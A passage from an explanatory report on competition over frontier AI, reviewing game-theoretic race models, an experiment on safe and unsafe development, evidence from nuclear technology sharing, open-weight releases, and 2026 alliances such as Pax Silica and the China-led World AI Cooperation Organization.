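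Fudenberg and Koh model firms that react to each other, and reach nearly the opposite conclusion about secrecy. If the risk is neither very low nor very high, both firms in their model can keep to the speed at which safety knowledge advances, because each threatens to race if the other does. The threat works only if each firm can see the other speeding up. If firms hide their internal models until they deploy them, one that cheats can race at full speed throughout the delay and build a lead that the other never closes.

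They find that restraint in this middle range can last only if the delay is below a limit, which is quite sensitive to the level of danger. With the profits, discount rate and speed of safety progress from one of their examples, and a constant risk whenever AI is ahead of safety, raising the rate of disaster from 0.7 to 0.9 triples the longest delay at which restraint can last. When the risk is very low, no amount of openness stops the race, and when it is high enough, the firms can hold back however long the delay. Racing together remains an equilibrium for any delay, so openness can make restraint possible but doesn't guarantee it.

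The firms in this result start level and stay level, which is where the 2013 model predicts the worst outcome from openness. In that model, a team that learns its rival is close can only respond by speeding up. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm that sees its rival's capability can tell whether the rival is keeping to the safe pace. This is the strongest argument for close rivals to exchange capability information, but it assumes that they have an understanding about pace. If two governments have none, learning that they are level is mostly a reason to speed up.

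Researchers also disagree about whether a close race is more dangerous. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, models a laggard that can use a risky technology before anyone has learned to make it safe. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is weak, it waits until it has caught up. If the rivals are very hostile and the laggard is fairly close behind, it gambles on the unsafe technology. Catching up then makes the race safer, because the laggard no longer needs to gamble. Telling such a laggard that it is slightly behind could therefore be worse than telling it that it is level.

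Other models do allow deals. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) study a pact in which the leader shares discoveries and the laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology. This pact involves sharing know-how, not just information about how far each side has got.

### What people did in an experiment

People often don't calculate their best responses, though game theorists assume that they do. Fernández Domingos and Han tested how people behave in a game of Safe and Unsafe development, in which an Unsafe winner may lose everything. They recruited volunteers online and analysed 2,888 decisions by 338 of them. The game's rules are based on *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019), which models players who copy successful strategies. In that model, when AI supremacy is near and haste makes a team one and a half times as fast, reckless strategies spread unless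 the risk of a setback is above roughly 78%.

The volunteers were less sensitive to risk than Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted. Before collecting the data, they expected players to be safer when the maximum risk of a setback was 90% than when it was 60%, but players in the main sample chose Unsafe 56% of the time at both levels. A group added later, with a 10% risk, chose Unsafe 64% of the time. They had also predicted that players' attitudes to risk, measured with a separate choice among gambles, would influence how often they played Unsafe, but the data didn't support this prediction either.

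The researchers then looked for other patterns in the data. This is weaker evidence, because anyone who looks at enough patterns will find some by chance. The clearest pattern was that players tended to choose Unsafe after their opponent had done so. In the most detailed analyses, the coefficient for the opponent's last move is 0.61 to 0.64, which means that a player who would otherwise choose Unsafe half the time would choose it about 65% of the time after the opponent did. Simpler analyses give coefficients of 0.83 to 0.86.

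But the regression planned in advance gives only 0.28, which would take the same player from 50% to 57%, and it narrowly misses the usual standard for statistical significance (p = 0.057). This regression allows for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout the game, so part of the larger figure may reflect reckless pairs instead of players reacting to each other. The true effect is probably positive, but its size is uncertain.

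The paper's title says that falling behind drives unsafe development, but the evidence for this is weak. In the most detailed analysis, being one step behind raised a player's chance of choosing Unsafe from 50% to about 57%, but only if both players had just chosen Safe. The result is barely significant (p = 0.048), and it loses significance if the analysis leaves out the player's first-round choice. If the player had just chosen Unsafe and the opponent Safe, being ahead went with more Unsafe play instead. In simpler versions of the analysis, being ahead also went with slightly more Unsafe play overall. Unsafe moves put a player ahead, so it is hard to separate cause from effect.

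The volunteers seem to have responded more to how their opponent behaved than to how far the opponent had got. If that pattern is real, the kind of information governments exchange matters. A state that showed its rival evidence of careful testing might get some care in return, while one that showed only its scores might not. But the game is limited evidence about states, because the bonus was only a few pounds and a setback hurt only the player who suffered it.

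The experiment also can't settle the disagreement between the race models, because it had no comparison group that played without information about the opponent. After each round, every player saw the opponent's last move, progress, earnings and accumulated risk.

A better test would give pairs of players random head starts, so that chance rather than earlier play decided how close they were. Some pairs would see each other's progress, some only each other's last move, some both and some neither. A setback should cost both players money, as a disaster harms both sides in the models. In half the games the player ahead at the end would win for certain, and in the other half being ahead would only raise the chance of winning.

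The 2013 model implies that when the leader always wins, seeing that a rival is close should make players more reckless, and seeing that a rival is far away should make them more careful. If Emery-Xu and colleagues are right, openness should make the race safer on average when a lottery decides the winner.

Detecting a difference as large as the one between the 10% and 60% groups would take roughly 135 players in each version, and more in practice because paired players influence each other. A version in which players choose whether to reveal their progress and can lie about it would also be useful, because it is much closer to what governments do.

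## Does sharing the technology itself slow a race or draw more states into it?

Information about a rival's progress changes what a government believes, while know-how also changes what it can build. Giving know-how to a competitor can still slow a race, because much of the reason to hurry is the chance of getting ahead, and a company can't get ahead with discoveries it gives away. Whether sharing slows a race in practice depends mostly on who else receives the technology and how much the giver keeps back.

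### If every company published everything

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, works out the most favourable case in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. Three identical companies start with AI that can automate the engineering in AI research, and each is trying to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each chooses what share of its computing power to devote to making its models more capable. A larger share lets a company reach the goal sooner, and getting there first improves its chance of winning a large commercial prize. But moving faster leaves less time for safety research, which raises the chance of a catastrophe that destroys the value of all three companies.

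Suppose one of three companies considers slowing down enough to finish a month later. With Gan's numbers, the delay lowers its expected payoff by 0.25% because the money comes later, and by another 2.5% because a rival is more likely to win the prize. Let V be the percentage by which each company's expected payoff would rise, through a better chance of survival, if all three took an extra month. One company accounts for only a third of the danger, so its own delay gains it only V/3. It will accept the delay if V/3 is more than 2.75%, so V must exceed about 8.3%.

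If a common rule delayed all three companies, none would lose ground to the others. Each would give up only the 0.25% and gain the whole of V, so they would keep slowing down until V had fallen to 0.25%.

Publication has the same effect without any rule about speed. If every company publishes its capability findings at once, all three share the same knowledge, and research by any of them brings the finish closer for all. No company can get ahead, so the 2.5% disappears. A company that slows down enough to delay the common finish by a month also gains all of V, because no rival is advancing separately.

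| Case in Gan's scenario | Computing power spent on capability | Months to the finish | Chance of catastrophe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two companies race | 11% | 27.7 | 53% |
| Three companies race | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Four companies race | 95% | 14.6 | 81% |
| Three companies, prize awarded by lottery whatever their speed | 0.33% | 55 | 12% |
| Three companies under a common rule, or publishing everything at once | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |

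Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and then set the value of a head start so that three racing companies would choose that speed. The 69 months is a result that depends on those inputs. If racing carries a 25% chance of catastrophe, the common rule cuts it to 3.8%, a much smaller gain in absolute terms.

If the risk were 5%, nearer to the median forecasts in surveys of AI researchers, V for the racing companies would be only 0.31%, barely above the 0.25% at which even a common rule would no longer slow them down. Full publication would then probably slow them only modestly. Cooperation between states faces the same difficulty when their leaders think the danger is small, because publishing removes the reason to beat a rival, but each side still wants the technology soon.

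### Delays, secrets and outsiders

Real companies would publish late and keep some things back. In Gan's model, a year's head start over two equally advanced rivals raises a company's chance of winning the prize from 33% to 55%. By the same formula, a three-month head start raises it to about 39%, so a short delay in publishing brings back a small part of the contest, though Gan doesn't model such delays directly. A related case gives some idea of the damage if the contest came back in full. When the companies compete for the prize but each accounts for all the danger its own research adds, the chance of catastrophe is 33%, compared with 6% under the common rule.

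Secret research is a bigger problem. Suppose two companies keep to the 69-month pace while the third pretends to but races. By Gan's formulas, the third would finish 51 months early and win the prize about 96% of the time. The chance of catastrophe would rise from 6% to nearly 40%, and the third company would bear that risk too, but its expected payoff would still rise by about 40%. The slower the others go, the more a company gains by racing in secret. For publication to work, inspectors would have to see what the companies' computers were doing, because counting papers would not reveal unpublished research.

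The result also depends on the assumption that the companies are identical. If one has ten times the chips of another, it can use the same published discovery much sooner and on a larger scale. Publishing findings removes the advantage of knowing something first, but a country with most of the world's computing capacity would still have a considerable lead. Knowing this, its rivals might stockpile chips instead of keeping discoveries secret.

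Gan doesn't account for published findings also reaching people outside the arrangement, including foreign competitors. A foreign company that read everything and published nothing would start from the shared frontier and advance in private. The table gives a rough idea of the effect of adding a competitor, since going from three companies to four raises the risk from 75% to 81%. In that comparison, Gan divides the danger among the companies, however many there are. If each company instead adds a fixed amount of danger, individual companies may slow down as more join, but the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculates.

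Another objection to publishing AI methods is that people could misuse them. The catastrophe in this model is a loss of control over AI, which the companies want to avoid because it would ruin them too. A criminal group that used the methods to break into hospital computers would have no such reason for restraint. Publishing safety findings is much less dangerous, but it wouldn't end the race, because a company could read them all and still gain from finishing first.

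### Technology in return for restraint

A government that won't publish its discoveries might still trade some of them. Stafford and Trager model two states that build up AI knowledge step by step. A state that does research spends resources in each period and may make a discovery, but may also cause an accident that hurts both states. At some unknown step, the discovery is "transformative AI", a breakthrough that gives the winner a lasting advantage and does the loser lasting harm.

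The states can avoid the race with a deal in which the laggard stops doing research and the leader hands over one older discovery each time it makes a new one, so the gap between them stays the same. If either side breaks the deal, both race from then on. The laggard gets a growing stock of technology without paying for research, and the leader is sure to reach transformative AI first. The deal also leads to fewer accidents, because only one state is trying new things and the other copies designs that have already worked.

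The deal holds only if both sides prefer it to racing, which depends on the gap between them. In one example from the model, a step of knowledge is worth 0.9 per period to a state that has it alone, and 0.45 to each state if both have it. Winning the race is worth 1 per period and losing is worth −4. If the leader withholds one step and lets the race begin, it keeps an extra 0.45 per period, worth about 9 in total at the model's discount rate. But it also risks more accidents and might lose the race, which would leave it 5 per period worse off than winning, or about 100 in total.

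Both states stay in the deal only when the laggard is two steps behind, which Stafford and Trager call the Goldilocks effect. If the laggard is three or more steps behind, it is so unlikely to win that the leader breaks the deal. If it is one step behind, its chances are good enough that it would rather race.

Surprisingly, higher stakes can make the deal easier to sustain. If the harm from losing falls from 4 to 1 in this example, the laggard will accept the deal at any gap, but the leader no longer fears losing enough to keep sharing. When ordinary AI knowledge is valuable enough, the deal fails at every gap because neither side wants to give up what it could gain on its own. When that knowledge is worth very little, a distant laggard may drop out of the race without being offered anything.

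Paying the laggard to stay out of the race would be simpler than sharing technology, but it can fail where sharing works. As the gap grows, the laggard eventually falls too far behind to be a threat, and the leader has no reason to keep paying. A laggard that foresees this will start racing just before the payments stop. The leader will anticipate that and stop paying even earlier, and the same reasoning repeats until the deal fails from the start. Sharing technology avoids this problem because it keeps the laggard close enough to start racing again. A government that wants such a deal therefore has to leave its rival able to break it, which may be hard to explain to voters.

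The deal can survive some cheating, and it doesn't always need perfect monitoring. Stafford and Trager found that it can hold even if the leader can't see whether the laggard is doing secret research, mainly when transformative AI is probably a long way off or accidents are likely or severe. It can also hold when the laggard can't see the leader's discoveries. In that case the leader hands over one step on a fixed schedule, though a run of bad luck can leave it with nothing to hand over, and the laggard can't tell this from cheating. These results are least reassuring in the situation that worries people most, when both governments think the decisive breakthrough is close, because the laggard then has little future technology to look forward to and a better reason to gamble.

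Stafford and Trager think the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty worked in roughly this way. By the end of 1966, the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed on a draft that would stop the spread of nuclear weapons, but countries without them objected to a permanent division between nuclear and non-nuclear states. According to a 1958 American intelligence estimate, several of these countries could have built a bomb within a decade. The superpowers began revising the draft in 1967, and the final treaty promises "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment and information for peaceful uses. This looks a lot like a leader sharing technology with laggards that were close enough to compete, in return for their staying out of the race.

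The history is disputed. Dane Swango, whom Stafford and Trager cite, argues that the United States had not committed to helping states that renounced the bomb, and it went on sharing technology with some that stayed outside the treaty. Security guarantees from the superpowers also gave their allies a reason to sign. The promise of technology probably helped get the treaty through, but it is hard to say how many bombs it prevented.

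### When a leader prefers to keep its rival poor

In Stafford and Trager's model, the laggard promises restraint in return for technology. *Geopolitical Frictions and Technology Transfers* (Camacho, Garfinkel and colleagues, 2025) studies a laggard that promises nothing. In their model, a leader first decides whether to offer the laggard a dual-use technology, one with both civilian and military uses, and the laggard decides whether to accept. Both countries then divide their resources between weapons and consumer goods. If there is peace, each consumes its own goods. If there is conflict, they fight over all the goods they have made, and each country's share of the goods equals its share of the weapons.

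The results are easiest to see if conflict is certain and the countries have equal workforces. A laggard with a third of the leader's productivity or less puts everything it has into weapons, since it gains more by fighting over the leader's goods than by making its own. Sharing technology with it would at first only help it make more weapons. Above a third, the laggard makes both weapons and goods, and the leader gains from the laggard's growth because there are more goods to fight over.

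The table uses their formulas to compare the leader's payoff with and without a transfer that makes the laggard as productive as the leader.

| Laggard's productivity (leader = 1) | Leader's payoff without the transfer | Leader's payoff with it | Leader's choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05 | 0.64 | 0.50 | Refuses |
| 0.125 | 0.50 | 0.50 | Indifferent |
| 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.50 | Shares |
| 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.50 | Shares |

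The leader therefore refuses to help a country whose productivity is below an eighth of its own. Camacho and colleagues call this a "low-technology trap". The trap is bigger if the laggard can absorb only part of the technology. When the transfer would raise the laggard's productivity to only 0.6, the leader refuses any laggard below 0.225. A better chance of peace shrinks the trap. If conflict is only 50% likely, the leader shares with any country above about 0.05.

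Both countries arm more heavily after the transfer, even when both gain from it. For example, when the laggard's productivity is a third, it and the leader each spend a third of a unit on weapons before the transfer and half a unit afterwards. They would gain more if they also agreed to limit weapons, but in the model nobody could enforce such an agreement.

In both this model and Stafford and Trager's, a leader often has little reason to share with a country that is very far behind. In the AI race model, such a country poses too little threat for the leader to need to offer it anything, while in the model of guns and consumer goods, the leader fears that sharing would make the country a threat. A leader that followed both arguments would mostly offer know-how to countries in the middle, and would want a promise of restraint from those that might use it against the leader.

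Camacho and colleagues also look for the pattern in patents that inventors filed abroad between 1995 and 2018, using economic sanctions as a sign of likely conflict. When sanctions were in place, fewer patents went from leading countries to lagging ones, particularly if the technological gap was large or the lagging country had little capacity to absorb new technology. This fits the theory, but patents are a rough measure of technology transfer because inventors file abroad partly to stop others there from copying their inventions, and the most dangerous know-how tends to stay secret. The data also don't measure whether technology transfers led any state to arm.

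### What happened when states shared nuclear technology

The nuclear record is better evidence on that question, because governments have shared civilian reactors, materials and training since the 1950s while trying to prevent the spread of weapons. Fuhrmann (*Spreading Temptation*, 2009) compiled more than 2,000 bilateral agreements on civilian nuclear cooperation signed from 1950 to 2000. Using statistical tests and short case studies of India and Pakistan, he found that countries that received help were more likely to start a weapons programme and more likely to succeed in building a bomb. The link was stronger for countries that faced security threats. It also held for help that looks harmless, such as training scientists or supplying research reactors.

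The main difficulty is that suppliers choose whom to help. *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side* (Fuhrmann, 2009) found that they tended to help allies and the enemies of their enemies, and that concern about the spread of weapons explained very little of their choices. An enemy of the supplier's enemy has a hostile neighbour, which also gives it a reason to want a bomb.

An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose 50 countries are under threat and 50 are not, and 10% of the first group and 1% of the second start weapons programmes, whether or not anyone helps them. If suppliers help 40 of the threatened countries and 10 of the others, 8.2% of the countries that got help start a programme, compared with 2.8% of the rest. Help would seem to nearly triple the risk even though it had no effect. Researchers can adjust for threats they can measure, such as past wars with neighbours,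 but a government's private fears are harder to measure.

Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues (2010) responded to Fuhrmann in *Correspondence*, published in the same journal. In separate work, Kroenig linked the spread of weapons to "sensitive" assistance, a narrower category than the one Fuhrmann studied. Hymans (2011) argued that civilian cooperation may often "subtly but seriously hamper" developing countries' ability to build weapons. If Hymans is right, a count of reactors and trained scientists would overstate a country's progress towards a bomb, because the same help could also weaken its weapons programme.

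International bodies also give aid. *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (Brown and Kaplow, 2014) studies the technical cooperation programme of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that promotes peaceful nuclear technology and inspects for its misuse. The paper calls the programme the most widely available source of assistance. It finds that states receiving IAEA help with the nuclear fuel cycle, which includes preparing and recycling reactor fuel, were more likely to pursue weapons. Enriching uranium or extracting plutonium for fuel can also supply material for a bomb. But a state that secretly wants a bomb will ask for this kind of help, so the link may partly reflect intentions that existed before the aid.

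Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, argues that nuclear power programmes rarely lead to nuclear weapons, contrary to the usual view. A power programme trains engineers and makes plutonium, but it also makes a country easier to watch and easier to punish. Spies can observe its reactors, its scientists and the equipment it has to buy from foreign firms, and it usually accepts inspections too. If it is caught building a bomb, sanctions could cut off the foreign supplies that its power stations need.

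Miller found that countries with nuclear energy programmes were not significantly more likely than other countries to pursue nuclear weapons. Among countries that already had weapons programmes, those with nuclear energy were not significantly more likely to get the bomb either. But only nine states have nuclear weapons today, and with so few cases a real effect could easily fail to reach statistical significance.

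Fuhrmann and Miller may both be partly right, because Fuhrmann measured nuclear cooperation agreements and Miller measured nuclear power programmes. An agreement can bring training and materials to a country that never builds a power station. A power programme creates long-lasting dependence, which can restrain a country from seeking weapons. Miller thinks this restraint exists largely because governments worried about the spread of weapons and designed inspections and sanctions to prevent it. On this view, sharing know-how is riskier when it doesn't create dependence.

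Conditions on the aid seem to matter as well. According to Stafford and Trager, Fuhrmann's study also shows that joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty made a state less likely to start a weapons programme. They also cite Rebecca Davis Gibbons, who found that the prospect of civilian technology persuaded some states to join. After India's nuclear explosion in 1974, most major suppliers required states to join such agreements before they would help. States that don't want a bomb have little to lose by joining, which probably explains some of the treaty's apparent effect. But Gibbons' evidence suggests that the offer of technology changed at least some states' decisions about joining.

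Competition between suppliers can undo such conditions. Miller mentions research suggesting that rival exporters lower their standards to win customers. The United States and China both offer AI technology to other countries, and a government that refuses American terms might be able to get similar technology from China.

### Where AI differs from nuclear technology

A country that has learned how a bomb works still needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which usually takes years and facilities that are hard to hide. A country that receives a finished AI model can run it the same day if it has enough chips. Chips are AI's closest equivalent to fissile material, and states can restrict their sale, but running a model takes far fewer chips than training one. The nuclear studies therefore probably understate how quickly states could use shared AI know-how, and perhaps how widely it would spread,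 since copying a model costs almost nothing.

Peaceful and dangerous uses are also harder to separate in AI than in nuclear technology. Nuclear inspectors can measure how much material a plant holds and check whether any is missing. A model that helps a hospital write software can also help a laboratory write code for its next model, without anything leaving the hospital. Stafford and Trager's deal needs a line between the technology the leader shares and the research the laggard gives up, and in AI the two sides would have to argue about where to draw it.

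Governments don't hold most of the know-how either. A British minister can offer another country a test method that AISI wrote, but not an American company's training recipe. Stafford and Trager allow for private research in their model as long as the state can control who gets it, for example through export rules. That control is plausible for chips but less so for an idea that a researcher takes to a new job.

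The dependence Miller describes has a close match in AI. A company can let foreigners use a model that runs on its own computers without giving them a copy, and it can monitor their use and cut them off. This would be much safer for the leader than handing over the model. But Stafford and Trager treat such access as another form of payment to the laggard, with the same weakness as cash. The laggard learns little about how to build its own model, so the gap can widen until the leader no longer needs the deal. The laggard would also find it hard to rely on access that the leader can easily withdraw.

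### Sharing that no government arranged

Companies share a great deal of AI without any agreement between states, mainly by releasing open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. These releases differ from Gan's complete publication because a company may release a finished model but keep its training data and methods, so rivals can use the model without learning how to make the next one. The leading companies mostly keep their best models closed, so they can study what their followers release while giving little back, and the race among the leaders continues much as before.

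Open-weight models might still slow that contest by making it less profitable. In Gan's model, the prize makes up half of the total value companies are competing to keep or win. If it makes up only a quarter, with the effect of a head start unchanged, racing companies use about 8% of their computing power for capability instead of 50%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 49%. Free models that are nearly as good as the best ones could shrink the prize. But they would also take ordinary customers from every company, including the ones that lose the race. If the value of losing fell as much as the value of winning, the companies would have as much reason to hurry as before.

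Open-weight releases could also bring in new competitors. A developer with modest funds can adapt an open-weight model instead of training one from scratch, though most people who do this are building products and are far from the frontier. They are unlikely to become Gan's fourth racer without a lot of computing power. Misuse is the more immediate danger, because a release reaches everyone at once.

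Technology can also pass from the trailing state to the leader. In November 2026, the chairs of two US House committees reported that American firms were using Chinese open-weight models. No agreement between the two governments provided for this. A Chinese developer gains users and influence by releasing a model openly, but it can't demand restraint from the firms that download it, and the American government has promised nothing in return. China also can't cut these firms off as a supplier of reactor fuel could, because they can keep running the copies they already have.

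This sharing could slow the race or speed it up. If cheap Chinese models reduce what American companies expect to earn from being first, those companies may have less money and less reason to race. If officials in Washington treat the models as a threat, they may put more effort into staying ahead. The report by the House chairs is evidence that the second reaction is possible, though a warning from two committees doesn't show that anyone has changed how fast they build AI.

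Open releases also make Stafford and Trager's deal harder to arrange. A leader can reward restraint only with something the laggard can't get elsewhere, and each capable model that a company publishes leaves the leader with less to offer. If the United States wanted to offer a third country AI technology in return for a promise, it would have to offer chips, access to closed models or help with using them, because the country could already download open models from a Chinese company without promising anything.

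## How do governments cooperate on AI and race at the same time?

A government can trade technology for promises only if it controls who else gets that technology. In November 2026 the United States tried to tighten its control. On the 15th it signed a declaration with nine partners on protecting AI technology together, and on the 16th the Commerce Department made it harder for Chinese companies to use advanced American chips in other countries. Three days later President Trump met China's president, Xi Jinping, in Shenzhen. According to the United States, they agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI.

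A government can work with its allies to get ahead of a rival and still want to talk to that rival about accidents. It is less clear whether either kind of cooperation slows the race or feeds it.

### Pax Silica

The State Department launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to secure what AI depends on, such as chips, minerals, energy and factories. The *Pax Silica Declaration* commits its members to very little. They encourage partnerships on everything from mineral refining to frontier models, and they will "endeavor" to give trusted partners access to the whole range of AI technology. They also stress cooperation in enforcing their own rules against "undue access" to sensitive technology.

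The Pax Silica consortium had quickly grown to 21 members by late June 2026, including the EU, Japan, South Korea, India, Britain, the United Arab Emirates and Kazakhstan, according to The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026). A looser statement on AI opportunity had 35 signatories.

Only ten governments signed the San Francisco Declaration in November: the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, India, Australia, Israel, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. The full text, which appears in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), mostly defines what the signatories want to protect. Sensitive technologies include goods, software, materials and knowledge that, if stolen, would give "hostile actors" a meaningful military or intelligence advantage, or undue economic leverage. Critical infrastructure includes ports, power systems and the digital platforms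 that run them.

The ten governments therefore agree on what to protect, but have not yet promised each other much technology. Israel National News' *Israel signs landmark US-led agreement to protect critical AI technologies* describes preventing leaks of technological knowledge as a central objective. The signatories also agreed to set up working groups, and the State Department proposed five, on subjects such as AI adoption, supply chains and security. At the meeting where they signed, delegates discussed what the groups could deliver in the next six months, according to *Omran Sharaf participates in Pax Silica Founders Retreat in San Francisco* (2026) from WAM, the Emirati state news agency.

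The definition of sensitive technology leaves room for argument. Copying a model's files from a company's servers is plainly theft. But a developer can also use distillation, which means training its own model on a stronger model's answers. If it collects those answers through ordinary paid accounts, it has taken no files and may only have broken the seller's terms of use. Governments could disagree about whether this is an illicit transfer or normal engineering. The declaration doesn't settle the question, so the working groups may have to.

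The signatories did not name China, but it is clearly the main outsider. Many of Pax Silica's members have not signed either. A News reported that Jacob Helberg, the American official who leads the initiative, expected Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission to sign within about a week. On 3 December, Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) still counted ten signatories. The Dutch signature would matter because a Dutch company makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. Bean points out in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* that Canada and Mexico are outside the initiative altogether. Canada's absence is odd, since it tests AI models with several of the members and has a safety partnership with Britain.

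### Does Pax Silica pool know-how to outpace China?

In a speech at the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, Helberg presented Pax Silica as part of winning the AI race, which he divided into contests to build the best technology, make American systems the global default, and secure supply chains. The State Department described the initiative more gently at its launch, saying it was "not about isolating others", according to LatestLY, and that the department wanted to coordinate with partners who wished to stay competitive.

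A country can try to beat China without trying to cut it off, so both descriptions can be true. Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands contribute parts of the chip supply chain, Gulf states contribute money, and most of the other members contribute minerals, ports or customers. In return they hope for access to AI technology, much of it American. "Pooling know-how" is a poor description of this exchange, because the members would mostly buy or rent the technology without learning how to build it.

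This arrangement keeps them dependent on the United States, and Helberg seems comfortable with that. According to XYZ's *UE podpisała deklarację w sprawie przystąpienia do amerykańskiej inicjatywy Pax Silica*, he has described Pax Silica as an American alternative to efforts such as the UN's Global Digital Compact, which emphasises "digital sovereignty". He thinks sovereignty can lead countries to pay for inefficient copies of what already exists. Critics in Europe see the arrangement as submission. infoLibre's *La Unión Europea se une a la Pax Silica* (2026), translated from the French site Mediapart, calls the EU's accession "advanced vassalage".

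Sharing can be safer when partners depend on the supplier, as it was with reactor fuel, because the supplier can cut them off if they break the rules. But partners in AI agreements have promised so little that the United States would have few rules to enforce this way, mainly the one against passing the technology to China.

So far the group has done less than either its supporters or its critics suggest. Bean, who supports the initiative, found few tangible results in the months after the June summit. He listed a training programme with Stanford University, a proposed industrial park in the Philippines and a pilot project to track cargo through Panama, which could also help catch smuggled chips. The Panama project would cost $50 million, according to Bureaucracy Times; Bean's figure of $50 billion is presumably a slip. Bureaucracy Times also mentions a proposed $250 million fund and asks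 who will pay for it and monitor it. The fund would equal about 0.5 per cent of what Alibaba alone has said it will invest in AI.

Pax Silica probably affects the race more by limiting what China can obtain than by speeding up its members. If it works, it would widen the gap between the United States and China. Whether a wider gap makes a race safer depends on how strongly the country that is behind fears losing, and the race models differ on that.

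### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China promotes a group of its own. On 16 July 2026, representatives of 29 countries signed the founding agreement of the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai, where it will be based. The founders include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan, South Africa and Kenya, but no EU or G7 members. Seven more countries, including Iran and Vietnam, signed on 31 July, according to Fudan University (2026), and the total later reached 38. China was the first to ratify, according to La Verità's *La Cina vuole dettare le regole dell'intelligenza artificiale. L'Europa resta indietro*.

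The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization has a firmer legal basis than Pax Silica, because governments are ratifying or formally accepting an agreement instead of endorsing a declaration. The Russian business site Klerk (2026) reports that Russia's acceptance took effect on 26 November. This legal basis doesn't necessarily give members firm duties. Klerk describes the organisation's job as helping countries exchange experience and technology, align their national strategies and run joint research and training. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from a group of mostly post-Soviet communications agencies, also lists harmonising technical standards and supporting open-source software.

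| | Pax Silica | World AI Cooperation Organization |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Leading state | United States | China |
| Start | December 2025 | July 2026 |
| Size | 21 members listed in June 2026 | 29 founders, later 38 signatories |
| Legal form | Declarations that do not bind | Agreement that governments ratify or accept |
| What members are to share | Access to AI technology, and protection of it | Experience, technology, standards and open-source tools |
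| Leader's description | Coordination among trusted partners | Cooperation for the benefit of all humanity |

Chinese officials present the organisation as inclusive. The founding agreement follows the purposes of the UN Charter and aims to benefit all humanity, according to the Chinese foreign ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). The ministry had earlier said it wanted to bridge the "AI divide" between rich and poor countries, according to China Daily's *Agreement on global AI organization signed* (2026). At the conference in Shanghai, Xi called for AI to be a "symphony" of international cooperation and criticised export limits on advanced chips.

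When reporters asked about the San Francisco Declaration, Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning said that nobody should be drawing ideological lines or "forming exclusive groupings". *Beijing Bristles As US, 9 Allies Sign AI Supply Chain Pact* (Tseng, 2026) quotes her in The Epoch Times, a newspaper hostile to the Chinese government, and Sky News Arabia (2026) reports the same reply.

China has an obvious interest in this position, because its rival holds most of the world's computing power and China would gain from a rule that everyone should share. Still, the claim to openness is partly true. China has invited more countries to join, and much of what it offers is open-weight software that outsiders can also download.

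The organisation would not help China much in the contest to build the most capable model. The United States, China and the EU hold about 95% of the world's AI computing capacity, so China's partners can add at most a few per cent. But they can offer users, markets and support for Chinese technical standards, which would help China gain ground in Helberg's contest to supply the global default. If a health ministry in Zambia builds its systems on a Chinese model and its accompanying standards, switching to an American supplier later will be expensive.

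This competition mostly benefits the poorer members, because two suppliers want their business. The danger is that the suppliers might concede too much to win it, for example by dropping conditions on how the buyer uses the technology.

### States that sign with both

Kazakhstan belongs to both groups. Its minister for AI, Zhaslan Madiyev, signed the country up to Pax Silica, according to the Government of Kazakhstan's *Kazakhstan Joins the Pax Silica Initiative*, and about three weeks later signed the World AI Cooperation Organization's founding agreement in Shanghai. Kazakhstan's president called the founding of the Chinese-backed organisation "a decision of historic significance", according to Akorda, the presidential website. He said that no country should remain only a consumer of AI and that each should be able to build its own infrastructure. This is quite close to the digital sovereignty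 that Helberg wants to replace.

No other country appears on both The National's list of 21 and the list of 29 founders in Supercar Blondie's *World AI Cooperation Organization has been formed with 29 countries*. But the groups overlap more than formal membership suggests. Indonesia is a founding member of the organisation in Shanghai, and Bean lists it among the countries that the second phase of the Panama project would cover. Kenya, another founder, also belongs to the international network of government testing bodies.

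A country can join both groups because neither forbids its members from joining the other. The texts might conflict in principle, since one group wants to keep technology from hostile actors and the other wants to spread it. In practice, Kazakhstan's promises to each side are vague enough that it can take American investment and Chinese training at the same time.

American export rules force third countries to choose between the United States and China, a choice the declarations allow them to avoid. If a company in Kazakhstan filled a data centre with advanced American chips and rented some of them to a Chinese developer, it could lose its access to the chips under the American rule of 16 November, whatever its government had signed in Shanghai.

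Countries that belong to both groups could also be useful to the rivals. Kenyan officials who help the British institute write a test of AI agents could propose the same test in Shanghai, so neither Washington nor Beijing would need to accept the other's methods directly. There is no sign yet that anyone has used a shared member this way, and a small testing team would need a lot of help to do it.

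### What Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026

Before 2026, the United States and China had held one official dialogue on AI, in May 2024. They issued no joint statement and announced no projects, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. That November, the White House said both countries had affirmed the need for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. The Trump administration then showed little interest in resuming AI safety talks, and the two governments mostly negotiated over chips.

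When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, the United States and China issued separate statements instead of a joint one, NOTUS reported. On 19 May a Chinese spokesman said the leaders had agreed to start a government-to-government dialogue on AI. The White House had not formally announced this, but Trump and his treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had both talked about it on television. Bessent described a protocol for best practices that would keep powerful models away from "non-state actors", such as criminals and terrorists. Trump said he wanted some guardrails but that it was hard to propose them while the two countries were competing.

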